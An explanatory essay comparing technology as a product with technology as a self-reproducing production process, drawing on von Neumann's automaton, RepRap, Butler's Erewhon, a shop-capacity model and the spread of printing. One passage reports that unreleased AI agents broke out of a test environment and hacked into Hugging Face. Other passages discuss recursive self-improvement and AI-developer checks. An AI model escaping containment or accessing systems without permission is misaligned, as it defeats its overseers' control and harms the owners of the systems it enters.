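# Technology as a product people use and technology as a production process that reproduces itself

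## Two ways of describing a technology

A technology is commonly described either as a product or as a production process. A product is something people acquire and use for their own purposes. A production process is an organised set of machines, people, materials and knowledge that turns inputs into outputs. Some production processes also make the equipment they run on, so running them maintains or expands them. Printing presses, factory machinery and artificial intelligence (AI) all fit both descriptions to some degree. The choice of description affects whether one looks for control with the user or with whoever keeps the process supplied and decides what it makes next.

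Someone who buys a hammer to hang a picture has that purpose before buying it, and using the hammer does nothing to produce another one. A machine shop, which cuts metal with lathes, milling machines and drills, can help produce its own equipment. Suppose it makes gears, spindles and lead screws (the long threaded rods that move a lathe's cutting tool along the work) and sells them to a factory that builds lathes. When the shop buys one of those lathes to replace a worn one, parts it made earlier return as equipment and affect what it can make later.

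That return is a production loop, a chain of production whose outputs come back as inputs to the same chain. The shop's loop is short, but a longer one runs from a steel mill to a lathe, then to the heavy rollers that flatten steel, and back to the mill. Self-reproduction is a process making the things it consists of, so that it can continue or multiply. A sawmill that burns its own sawdust to dry its timber has a production loop but doesn't reproduce itself, because it doesn't make saws. The machine shop and the lathe factory together use lathes to make more lathes. If they have ten lathes between them and each lasts ten years, they must keep one new lathe a year to maintain that number, and if they keep two, the number grows.

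A production process that reproduces itself can still depend on people. Machinists run the lathes, an engineer draws the parts, and somebody pays for the steel. Describing the process this way also doesn't imply that machines want more machines. The share of its necessary inputs that a process makes is called closure, and it can be large or small.

Subordination is a separate condition, in which people adjust their pace, aims or choices to what a process requires and cannot leave it without unacceptable loss. A baker who gets up at four because dough takes hours to rise has adjusted to a process, but is not subordinate to it if they could easily take other work. Salon's introduction to an interview with the writer Cory Doctorow explains his two terms for the contrast. A centaur is a person whom a machine assists, and a reverse centaur is a person whom the machine, in effect, rides. Salon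 gives the examples of Uber and Amazon, where algorithms direct poorly paid work.

Self-reproduction and subordination are separate conditions, though people often treat them as if the first implied the second. A sourdough starter, the live culture that bakers keep in a jar, makes more of itself whenever somebody feeds it flour and water, but the baker can throw it out at any time. A delivery app doesn't make more delivery apps, yet it may set the route and pace of a driver who has rent due and no other offer. The two conditions may well be linked in particular cases, but that link needs its own argument.

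### One machine under both descriptions

The same object can fit both descriptions. A retired teacher who buys a lathe to turn chess pieces has bought a product. In a machine shop, the same model cuts lead screws for more lathes, so it is part of a process that reproduces itself. Similarly, a blacksmith uses a hammer to forge hammer heads. The two descriptions differ in how much they include. The first covers the object and its user, while the second covers the chain of production that made the object and that the object may in turn supply.

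Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, described AI in both ways in a single conversation in September 2026. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Huang said that what people experience in the end may be a software product, but that the industry behind it has to manufacture things. He described that industry as a five-layer cake. From bottom to top, the layers are energy, chips, the data centres he calls AI factories, models, and applications in fields such as law, medicine and manufacturing. A customer of a legal application deals directly with only the top layer. This stack becomes a loop where something from an upper layer goes back down, for instance where engineers use a model to write the code that trains the next model.

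No single author seems to have put the distinction in these words. It combines ideas that developed separately. Aristotle held that natural things have the source of their growth within them, while a made thing gets its form and purpose from outside. He remarked that if someone planted a wooden bed and anything grew, it would be a tree. Marx and later economists asked how an economy replaces the goods it uses up, including machines. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. The worry about people serving their machines developed separately, through philosophers of technology such as Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul. Ellul thought it was a serious error to regard modern technology as simply a tool.

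### "It is just a tool"

Ellul opposed the instrumental view, which holds that technology is a neutral means whose effects depend on its users' aims. Salon gives the everyday version, in which rockets can explore space or bomb villages and drugs can heal or poison, so what matters is who uses them and how. This version is easy to attack because a rocket suits some purposes much better than others, and its designers settled much of that before anyone used it.

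The better defenses of the view that technology is a tool do not depend on calling it neutral. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, and regulate and reflect on its own conduct. On Margaryan's account, current machines do none of this, so the purposes in any use of AI belong to people. Describing machines as rivals seems to transfer agency from people to machines, but the people who benefit are those who design and control the machines. One reason to insist on the word "tool" is that it keeps attention on those people.

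A second defence concerns where a technology has its effects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, building applications, a person or firm deciding to use one, and use spreading slowly through a society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. The gains from electric power took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to appear in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign whole factories around production lines. A tool for predicting sepsis, from the health software company Epic,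 looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. If benefits and risks arise mainly when people put AI to use, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then hospitals, firms and regulators have many chances to test it, restrict it or reject it.

This is a strong position, and it holds even if AI is powerful and important. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

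Nvidia's Huang gave the most prominent description of AI as a product in 2026. In July he said that people should treat AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) as tools, not as humanlike beings (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings*). A Chinese news brief, 财联社's *黄仁勋称AI没有意识* (2026), reports that he put them on a level with robot vacuum cleaners and dishwashers. In September, when Klein asked him about AI systems that their makers cannot control, he answered "Don't ship the product" (Dina, 2026, *Don't ship the product*). Business Today's *If you’re not confident... don’t release it* reports that he also thinks market forces already give companies the right incentive, that no new laws are necessary, and that a company that feels its development slipping out of control should pause, fix the problem and carry on. Nvidia sells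 chips to these companies and so has a stake in the answer, but that doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

The rule is sensible for products. It places the check at release, when a product passes from its maker to its users, which is where product liability law has long placed much of the responsibility. But Klein and Huang were discussing unreleased OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huang saw this difficulty and, as Dina reports, added a demand about the production process: testers must isolate their agents properly, and if the laboratories say they cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

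Huang's remarks on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems that do the same in turn, show the same gap. Some authors reserve the term for cases where no human helps, but Huang uses it more loosely. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he described it as a bundle of reasonable engineering methods, according to 龙, in *黄仁勋发声*. A system accumulates skills and reflects on its errors, engineers adapt it without retraining the underlying model, and later they retrain that model on the system's experience. Huang argued that a company may do all this internally, so long as it evaluates and tests the product at release. But he had just described a production loop, and the results that matter most to its operation are the ones that go back into it. A model that a company's engineers use to build its successor is already in use, whether or not any customer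 ever sees it, and a test at release comes too late to affect that use.

Developers can place checks inside the loop in which models help improve later models. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that at the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. It is unclear whether two weeks is long enough to find anything. The rule makes sense only if the technology is described as a production process, because it delays a use that has no outside customer.

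Defenders of the instrumental view do recognize some loops. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes one in which better self-driving cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data, which yielded better cars. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours, while the cars took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could exceed the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that loops in the outside world run slowly. They also say that the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to AI's effects, since those come from deployment. That inference is weakest where developers are themselves the users, because then deployment and development are the same activity. The instrumental view explains much about what a finished tool does in somebody's hands, but it does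 not address what using the tool contributes to the next one, who has to keep the chain supplied, or whether those people could stop.

Asking about production loops does not require calling AI an agent. A machine shop makes parts for lathes without being one. The historian Yuval Harari does call AI an agent, and Margaryan sets out to refute his claim that AI "is not a tool". One can accept Margaryan's whole argument about intention and still ask about production loops. Margaryan goes some way in that direction, warning that people may come to depend on AI tools and the logic built into them. Margaryan also reminds readers that J.C.R. Licklider, an early advocate of close partnership between people and computers, conceded in 1960 that people might stay in the loop more to serve the machines than to be served.

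### Three questions to put to a technology

The gaps in the instrumental view suggest three questions, which apply equally to a printing press, a power loom, or an AI model.

A technology can also be described by how much it helps to make more of itself, though hardly any technology does the whole job. A hammer used to hang pictures does not help at all, while a lathe helps a great deal. The process may produce copies of the same thing or a better successor, and only a better successor changes what the next round can do. With AI, the interest is mostly in successors. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, described the way its model generations speed one another up as a "closed loop", though the phrase does not establish how closed the loop is.

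People must still supply some of the inputs to a production process. For the machine shop, these would include steel, electricity, skilled hands, drawings and paying customers. For AI, they would include Huang's lower layers of energy, chips and data centres, as well as researchers, money and permission to build. Whoever supplies an essential input has some power, because they can withhold it. How much power they have depends on whether there are other suppliers and how much they would lose by withholding it, so a long list of human inputs does not by itself put people in charge. For example, a factory may need five hundred workers and still give each of them very little say.

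In a production process that reproduces itself, someone may choose the direction of the next round, such as whether the next lathe will be faster or more accurate, or customers' orders may determine it without anyone deciding. In AI, the question of who sets the direction became a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some employees at Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control. Amodei had also said, in 2024, that AI systems might come to lead research groups and would then "be ordering humans" or other AI systems around, which closely matches the case where machines set the direction and people supply an input.

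The participants had different worries. According to EconoTimes, Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should not willingly let AI decide humanity's direction. Alexandr Wang of Meta feared that systems that build their successors without human help could exceed anyone's ability to steer them. Amodei said AI should not have political authority but could do bounded jobs, such as designing a cancer drug, on its own. Altman's worry fits the product description reasonably well, since a user can decide how much to entrust to a tool. Wang's does not, because it concerns a process that continues whatever any single user decides.

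It is also possible that no one in particular sets the direction. More than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter arguing that competition makes it very hard for any one company to slow down alone. When Klein put the letter to Huang, in the exchange that Dina describes, Huang disagreed and said that nobody is pushing the laboratories to ship untested products. Who is right depends on how much a company would lose by pausing. If it would lose little, its managers set the direction and can follow the advice "don't ship". If they would lose the business, the managers have also adjusted their choices to what the process needs, and the definition of subordination covers them as well as the people they employ.

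## What self-reproduction requires

A process that reproduces itself must be able to make the things it consists of, whoever sets its direction. Copying alone is not enough. If an engineer uses a photocopier to copy its own blueprints, the result is two sets of blueprints and still only one photocopier. A factory that can build from blueprints but cannot copy them also falls short. If it has blueprints of itself, it can build a second factory, but the second would have no blueprints and could not build a third.

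### Von Neumann's automaton

Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, described a machine that combines the two abilities. The book contains lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949 and a manuscript he began in 1952 and never finished. Arthur Burks edited both after von Neumann's death and completed the design.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so. He guessed that this size was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. His conclusion was meant to reconcile two observations. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it plus rules for building it, which suggests that each generation has to be simpler than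 the last. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated.

John von Neumann imagined his automaton floating among a practically unlimited supply of ready-made parts of about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut a joint, and simple switches. He left the question of fuel for later. He knew that if he chose parts as capable as whole organisms, he would be assuming what he wanted to explain, and that if he started with single atoms, he would get stuck on problems of physics.

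The design consists of three machines and a description. φ(X) is a coded description of a machine X. Physically, it is a chain of girders with a side piece for each 1 in the code and none for each 0.

- The constructor, A, takes φ(X) and builds X out of the parts around it, using up the chain as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes any chain, uses it up and makes two identical chains.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on and off in the right order.

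C first starts B, which turns φ(X) into two copies. It then starts A, which builds X and uses up one of the copies. Finally C ties the other copy to X and cuts the pair loose. So far X can be any machine at all, and nothing has reproduced itself. Now let X be the combination A + B + C:

1. At the start there is (A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C).
2. After B has run, there is (A + B + C) with two copies of φ(A + B + C).
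3. After A has run, there are two machines (A + B + C) and one copy of φ(A + B + C).
4. C ties that copy to the new machine and releases it.

The new machine has everything the old one started with. The old one has lost its description, so it cannot repeat the process, but Burks notes that this is easy to fix by having B make three copies instead of two, so that parent and child end up with one each. The argument is not circular, because von Neumann designed A, B and C to work for any X before he substituted A + B + C for X. In the later version of the design, the constructor also uses a starting stimulus to activate whatever it has built, a step Pesavento (1995) includes in his definition of the constructor. Without this stimulus, the offspring would be complete but inactive.

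The description is used in two ways in this cycle. A follows it as a set of instructions, and B copies it without regard to what it describes. Both uses are necessary. If only B worked, the result would be more and more copies of the description, as with the photocopier and its blueprints. A alone would build a child with no description, which could not reproduce itself.

The second job is necessary because A cannot build the description along with everything else. For that, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, without end. In von Neumann's 1952 manuscript, where the machine occupies squares on a grid, his code needed at least 2N + 12 squares to describe any machine that fits in a rectangle of N squares, so the description could never fit inside the machine. He therefore had the description cover only A, B and C, and left the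 description itself to the copier.

He had also considered doing without a description. A machine shop might contain a tool that examines any object, lists its parts and their connections, and builds another. If the tool were given itself to copy, this would be, in his words, "quite close to self-reproduction". He preferred descriptions partly because a description is a chain, which is much easier to copy than a machine whose parts connect in every direction. Also, inspecting a working machine requires stimulating it, which may change it, while a description stays still. He thought it very likely that direct copying would also lead to logical paradoxes, but he did not prove this.

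Living cells use DNA in both of these ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann's lectures came more than three years before the discovery of the double helix. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner summarises the scheme of constructor, copier and controller and places it in the history of DNA.

The scheme also explains how a process can make something other than itself, and how it can change. Let D be any further machine, and let the description cover A + B + C + D. The automaton then makes a D every time it copies itself, so it can produce useful goods as well as reproduce. If an error arises in the part of the description that covers D, all later generations make the altered version. An error in the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the next generation sterile. Whoever can edit the description therefore has considerable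 influence over the next generation. Von Neumann suggested counting inheritable change as part of self-reproduction, partly to exclude growing crystals, which make more of themselves but which nobody considers self-reproducing.

### Closure, and what it leaves out

Von Neumann showed that the organisation was possible, but he assumed a supply of parts and power, which a real process has to obtain. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, treat this as the central problem in designing such a system. To test for closure of parts, they imagine breaking the whole factory down into its components. If the factory cannot make every component, it lacks closure for parts. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible* adds that a fully closed factory must also make all the tools that make the components, which considerably lengthens the list of things it must produce.

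Freitas and Merkle distinguish three kinds of closure. A process has materials closure if it can turn the raw matter around it into everything it consists of. It has energy closure if it can generate enough energy in the right forms to drive all its steps. It has information closure if it can control all of those steps itself, which for most machinery means holding the designs and directing the work. A closed process can still take in material from its surroundings. For example, a closed factory on the Moon could use lunar soil as long as it did the digging itself.

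Labour belongs on the list too, though Freitas and Merkle treat people mainly as a possible source of control. They cite an argument that American factories, taken together, must be able to make more factories, since the factories could not have come from anywhere else. They also report the objection that this economy includes people and would soon stop if people did not have children. Their first reply is that medicine might one day abolish ageing, so an economy of people who never reproduced could last indefinitely. This does not help much, because people who never age must still learn the work, turn up for it and accept the terms. Their second reply is that a system which makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether people or machines control it. This definition is usable if one then asks separately where the labour comes from.

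Labour closure can be defined as the share of the necessary work that the process's own machines do. If workers count as part of the process, labour closure depends instead on whether the process feeds, trains and replaces them.

It is easy to overestimate how closed a process is. Freitas and Merkle mention Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, which made nearly every part of a car. Ford's ships brought ore, lumber and limestone from his own mines, mills and quarries, his rubber came from his own plantations in Brazil, and the complex made its own iron, steel, glass and tyres. But it produced cars, tractors and submarine chasers, not blast furnaces and presses, so its supply of car parts does not show that it could have built another River Rouge. Freitas and Merkle also offer computer viruses as proof that complete information closure is possible. A virus carries the instructions for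 its own copying, but it depends on computers it did not build and electricity it did not generate.

Engineers who have tried to design for closure have found that the last few per cent are the hardest. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), part of a NASA study, proposed a remotely controlled factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. The NASA team asked whether the factory could make every part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. Each machine the designers added to fill a gap had parts of its own, some of which created new gaps. Preliminary studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90 to 96% materials closure was attainable in particular cases. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which humans, unlike most other vertebrates, must get from food.

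At 96% closure, a lunar factory would need only one twenty-fifth as much freight from Earth as shipping everything would. The percentage is useful for estimating freight, but it overstates the factory's independence, because a factory without its microchips would lose much more than 4% of its capacity. Chips are also a poor choice for early production on the Moon, since making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

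### A printer that makes some of its own parts

The RepRap project gives away the design of a 3D printer, a machine that builds objects from layers of melted plastic, so that an owner can cheaply and easily make another printer for somebody else. For the doctoral thesis *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells had such a printer make a set of its own parts and assembled them into a working copy.

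According to the project's website, a RepRap makes 70% of itself. The project expects to raise this share by having future versions make their own circuitry, though not the chips. How much the 70% figure means depends on how the parts are counted. A bracket and a motor each count as one part, although the bracket is a single piece of plastic and the motor takes several industries to make. Counting by price or by the skill needed to make each part might give a quite different figure. Von Neumann's warning about the choice of elementary parts applies here, because a designer can shorten the list of parts the machine fails to make by buying parts that have more already built in.

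A RepRap printer depends on mains electricity for energy and on design files for information. Computers can copy these files, but people write and revise them. People also assemble the parts, as the printer's designers intended. They envisioned what biologists call mutualism, in which the printer makes its own parts and useful goods, and people assemble and maintain it in return.

*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) estimated that about 4,500 machines had been built in two and a half years. If all of them had descended from one printer, the number would have doubled about every two and a half months. But some were made from parts that no printer had printed. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that one of the project's developers delivered one of the first machines in the United States in person, as pieces of cut acrylic. The article is favorable to the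 project, but answers "Well, kinda" to its description of the printer as a "self-replicating manufacturing machine".

A RepRap reproduces itself in part, making a high share of its plastic parts but a low share of nearly everything else. Unlike von Neumann's constructor, it cannot build arbitrary machines from descriptions, but a critic quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that self-reproduction requires far less than that.

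The printer would also come closer to reproducing itself if we judged it together with the machines that make its motors and rods. A group of machines can reproduce itself even if no member can do so alone. In a workshop with a furnace, a lathe and a milling machine, the furnace casts rough iron frames, the lathe turns shafts and screws, and the milling machine cuts flat faces and gear teeth. None of them can make another of its own kind, but together they may be able to make all three. Likewise, in von Neumann's automaton, A only builds, B only copies and C only switches, and none of them can reproduce itself alone.

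So it makes sense to measure closure for a group rather than a single machine. But closure rises almost automatically as the group widens, because the group takes in more of its own suppliers. The workshop buys iron ore, while an economy that includes mines can produce its own. A claim of high closure therefore has to state which group it covers, and the wider the group, the less one can infer from the claim about a particular firm or machine inside it.

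### Systems that produce themselves and systems that produce something else

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela drew a very similar-sounding contrast between autopoietic, or self-producing, systems and allopoietic ones. The components of an autopoietic system keep producing one another and so maintain the system. A living cell does this by making its own enzymes and membrane. An allopoietic system produces something other than itself. Maturana and Varela (1980) hold that only the relations between the components matter, not what they are made of, so being made of metal does not by itself exclude a machine. Freitas and Merkle, who date the word "autopoiesis" to 1971, describe the theory as somewhat controversial.

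The distinction between allopoietic and autopoietic systems partly matches the one between products and production processes. According to *The Observer*, an essay on Maturana and Varela's ideas, Maturana wrote in 1970 that what matters about how computers function depends on how well they satisfy "the desires of their maker". A computer's purpose comes from outside it. So does a hammer's, though the buyer's purpose counts as well as the maker's.

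Maturana and Varela's distinction between allopoietic and autopoietic systems fits less well in other respects. A car factory is allopoietic because it makes cars, but it is still a production process. Their distinction sorts systems by what they produce, whereas the same lathe can be described as both a product and a process. Autopoiesis also means maintaining oneself rather than reproducing. A mule's body renews itself every day, even though the mule cannot breed. Von Neumann's automaton copies itself, but nothing in its design replaces its own worn parts.

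Autopoiesis also differs from production in how it treats supply. *Notes on Autopoiesis* explains that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs, only outside disturbances for which they compensate, whereas a production process by definition turns inputs into outputs. Maturana and Varela had good reasons to describe a cell from the inside, but closure is more useful for working out who supplies a process and what would happen if they stopped.

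### Butler's clover

Many people will still object that machines do not reproduce themselves, because people build them.

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed most of its machines after reading a treatise on the danger they pose. The treatise answers the objection that machines breed only because people make them do so. Red clover cannot reproduce unless the bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, and the bee is part of that system. To the complaint that no steam engine was ever built entirely by other steam engines, the treatise replies that every part of an engine has its own special breeders, and that a complicated machine is less like a single animal than like a city. This description also fits the workshop with the furnace, the lathe and the milling machine.

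It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. Some reviewers thought the machine chapters were an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd, which Butler denied in a preface.

His reply answers the objection as it stands. If needing outside help meant that something did not reproduce, then neither clover nor people, who need vitamin C from their food, would reproduce. It also makes no difference that people choose what to breed. Farmers select which maize to sow, and modern maize can hardly spread its seed without them, but it would be odd to conclude that maize doesn't reproduce.

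Butler's comparison with the bee also fails because people do more for a steam engine than a bee does for clover. A bee carries pollen, but it does not keep the plans for clover and cannot change them. The seed contains the description, and the plant's own cells read and copy it. With a steam engine, people keep, copy and change the drawings, follow them, and put the parts together. In von Neumann's terms, they do much of the work of A, B and C, and they also maintain φ.

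The objector is right that machines mostly do not reproduce themselves alone, but they can do so together with people, as Butler argues. Butler in a way grants the objection when he makes the bee part of the clover's reproductive system, since by the same reasoning engineers are part of the machines'. Once the two sides agree on where to draw the boundary, they have little left to dispute about the word. They can still ask how much of the work people do and what would happen if people stopped doing it. People's share of the work changed a great deal as machine tools took over jobs that craftsmen had done by hand, and the question of what would happen if people stopped can be approached with arithmetic.

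### A shop that runs short of fitters

Suppose a shop has 100 machines that build more of their own kind. Each can make 0.3 machines a year, and 10% of the stock wears out every year. In the first year the shop gains 30 machines and loses 10, so it ends with 120. As long as nothing else runs short, the stock grows by 20% a year and doubles in just under four years.

Now suppose that each new machine needs 500 hours of skilled fitting, in which a worker files and adjusts the parts until they run together properly, and that only 10,000 hours of this work are available each year. The shop can finish at most 20 machines a year, however many sets of parts it produces. In the first year it gains 20, loses 10 and ends with 110. In the second it gains 20 again but loses 11. Losses rise with the stock while additions stay at 20, so growth stops at 200 machines, when the yearly loss of a tenth of the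 stock also equals 20.

| Year | Machines, with unlimited fitting | Machines, with 10,000 hours of fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 110 |
| 2 | 144 | 119 |
| 5 | 249 | 141 |
| 10 | 619 | 165 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 188 |

The ceiling is the number of hours available divided by the product of the hours needed to build each machine and the share of machines that wears out each year, or 10,000 ÷ (500 × 0.1) = 200 machines. It does not depend on the rate at which machines make machines. At the ceiling, the shop has enough machines to build 60 a year but only enough hours to build 20, so it would still build 20 if an engineer doubled the speed of every machine.

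Cutting the fitting time does help. At 250 hours per machine the ceiling rises to 400, and if the machines took over nine tenths of the fitting it would be 2,000. But each of these is still a ceiling. To keep growing at 20% a year indefinitely, the shop would first have to get the fitting down to about 333 hours per machine and then cut it by a further sixth every year, or else find 20% more hours of skilled work every year. (Whether AI research can speed itself up depends on a similar condition, with the remaining human work in the place of the fitting.)

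The whole shop therefore depends on the fitters, even if their wages are a very small part of its costs. The ceiling would be the same whether closure measured by cost was 96% or 99%. With five fitters each working 2,000 hours a year, the ceiling is 200 machines. If one leaves and isn't replaced, it drops to 160. If all five leave, the shop builds nothing new and its stock shrinks by 10% a year.

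This pressure works slowly. The shop would take between six and seven years to lose half its machines, and the remaining ones could keep cutting parts for customers. The electricity company could stop production the same afternoon. The fitters' power over the shop depends on how quickly it can find a substitute for them, for instance by training new people or by making parts so exact that they need no adjusting. If it can train five new fitters within a year, it will have lost only 20 of its 200 machines by the time they start.

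## The printing press and the comparison with AI

A printing press makes none of its own parts, unlike the machines in that shop, which could cut parts for more machines and were limited only by the fitting. Even so, writers on AI often compare it with the press, which spread over much of Europe within fifty years and helped change how people learned, traded and worshipped.

### From punch to page

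Johannes Gutenberg had a working press in Mainz, on the Rhine, by about 1450. Printers in China had used carved wooden blocks for centuries, but a block prints only the page that somebody has carved on it. Gutenberg printed from separate metal letters, which a printer can rearrange for every new page. In its mature form the method had five steps:

1. A punchcutter carves a letter in relief on the end of a steel bar, called a punch.
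2. He strikes the punch into a small block of softer copper. The block, with the hollow letter in it, is the matrix.
3. A caster fits the matrix into the bottom of a hand mould, a two-part device that adjusts to the width of the letter, and pours in a molten alloy of lead, tin and antimony. When the metal has set, he opens the mould and takes out a piece of type.
4. A compositor arranges the type into lines and pages and locks them into a frame.
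5. Pressmen ink the type, lay paper over it and turn a screw that presses the two together.

One punch can strike many matrices, one matrix can cast thousands of letters, and one page of type can print hundreds of sheets before the compositor takes it apart and reuses the letters. Suppose a 200-page book has 2,000 characters to a page, and the printer owns 16,000 pieces of type, enough for eight pages. He prints 400 copies of those pages, breaks up the type and sets the next eight. By the end of the book, his type has printed 160 million characters, or 10,000 for each piece, but he still has only one press.

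To get another press, a printer had to go to a joiner, who built a wooden machine much like the screw presses that farmers used. The printer could pay for it out of his profits, but his first press did not make the second, just as a baker's first oven does not make the next one he buys. Type eventually came closer to reproducing itself. In the nineteenth century, founders learned to form a copper matrix on an existing piece of type by electroplating, so that one piece could be used to make thousands more.

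Gutenberg may not have had all five steps at the start. History of Information's *Computational Analytical Bibliography Makes Typographical Discovery* describes how the physicist Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the librarian Paul Needham compared high-resolution scans of his printed letters. Even simple characters such as the hyphen varied more than smeared ink or worn metal could explain. The two suggested that he built each letter out of simple shapes pressed into something like sand, and that casting the type destroyed the mould. If so, he had to make a new mould each time, and casting thousands of letters from one matrix came later, perhaps from other printers. This is still a hypothesis, and scholars continue to study the type of his 42-line Bible, as in *Analysis of the Gutenberg 42-line Bible types aided by type-image recognition*.

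### How the craft travelled

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) combines three historical catalogues and finds that printers had set up presses in 205 European cities by 1500. Italy had 56 of these cities, Germany 40, France 39 and England 3. The number of printing cities grew from one, Mainz, and doubled about every six and a half years on average, which looks like the growth of something that reproduces itself.

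The craft of printing reproduced itself through apprenticeship. The printers who founded these shops were almost all Germans, and most had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his partners or had learned from former apprentices. They guarded what they knew. The right proportions of lead, tin and antimony for type metal, which had to be hard and strong and keep its shape as it cooled, were a trade secret. When one of Gutenberg's first partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to take a press apart and destroy the evidence of their work before the heirs could get it.

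A new shop also needed money. Dittmar estimates that a full set of equipment cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages for a printer who could not make his own type, and the printer had to buy paper long before he sold any books. Many printers therefore wandered from town to town looking for a backer, and where they settled depended a good deal on chance. Two professors at the Sorbonne started the first press in Paris as their own project, and some years later workers from that press opened the city's first commercial shop.

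In early printing, people did the work of both von Neumann's copier and his constructor. A master copied the description by training an apprentice. The apprentice took that knowledge and skill to another town, where he found a joiner, cast the type and assembled the shop. The trade could grow only as fast as it trained such people and found them backers. *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (Dittmar 2013) counts more than 7,000 printing firms that had operated in over 300 cities by 1600.

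The number of books is harder to establish than the number of towns. CERL's *Incunabula Short Title Catalogue (ISTC)*, a database of printing before 1501, listed 30,596 editions in October 2024, including a few later ones that cataloguers had misdated. Few records show how many copies printers made of each. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* quotes the bibliographer Frederick Goff, who called an average of 400 copies "not an unreasonable assumption" when discussing one popular text. At that average, the editions in the database would total about 12 million copies. Historians' estimates run from about 8 million to more than 20 million, which would mean an average of about 260 to 650 copies per edition.

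The earliest known published account of how to cast type appeared in Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia* in 1540, when printers had already been at work for ninety years. Joseph Moxon, a London printer and globe maker, published a much fuller manual in his *Mechanick Exercises* in 1683–84, explaining how to build a press, cut punches and cast type. Printers could now print instructions for making printing equipment, but someone still had to build it, as with a photocopier that copies its own blueprints.

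Moxon thought that a craft of the hand could be learned only through practice, not from words. He also complained that punchcutters kept their work so secret that he knew of nobody who had learned it from another. The University of Cambridge's *First ever scientific study of typographic punches published* gives some support to his doubts. Researchers who examined surviving punches found that written records from the time were inaccurate and did not show how varied the methods were, so the manual alone would have given a reader an incomplete description.

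Texts travelled more easily than the craft of printing. Books were heavy and damp ruined them, and one set of contracts allowed a fifth to be added to the price for a journey of about 360 kilometres. Any printer could make a new edition from one printed copy, so if people in Strasbourg wanted a book from Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer would usually reprint it instead of having copies shipped.

Books also helped some of their readers become printers, who then made more books. Thomas Platter wandered penniless across Europe and began his formal schooling at eighteen. He worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for his books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a schoolmaster, professor and printer.

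But this loop did little to improve printing equipment, even though presses spread a great deal of knowledge. Dittmar reports that printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. Dutch book prices fell by about two thirds in the fifty years before 1500 and then took three centuries to halve, about a tenth of the earlier rate. Type-making changed even more slowly. According to CircuitousRoot's *Typographical pantograph to 1900*, its methods in the 1830s differed little from those of the fifteenth century.

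### Eisenstein and Johns on what print did

Historians disagree about how much of print's influence to credit to the machine. Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), argued that other historians had badly underrated the press. Each scribe who copied a text repeated earlier mistakes and added a few more. A printer could give hundreds of readers much the same words, tables and diagrams, so readers in different countries could compare notes, report mistakes and see them corrected in the next edition. Eisenstein called this consistency between copies fixity and thought that the rapid growth of learning depended on it.

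One of Eisenstein's examples is the astronomer Tycho Brahe. In 1563, when he was sixteen, he watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close to each other and found that the older tables, based on Ptolemy, were wrong about the date by a month, and the newer ones, based on Copernicus, by several days. Eisenstein's point was that printing let a student have both sets of tables in front of him. Another example is Abraham Ortelius, who published an atlas in 1570 and used corrections and new maps from his readers in later editions. This was a production loop, because one edition helped to produce a better one, but it did not improve the press itself.

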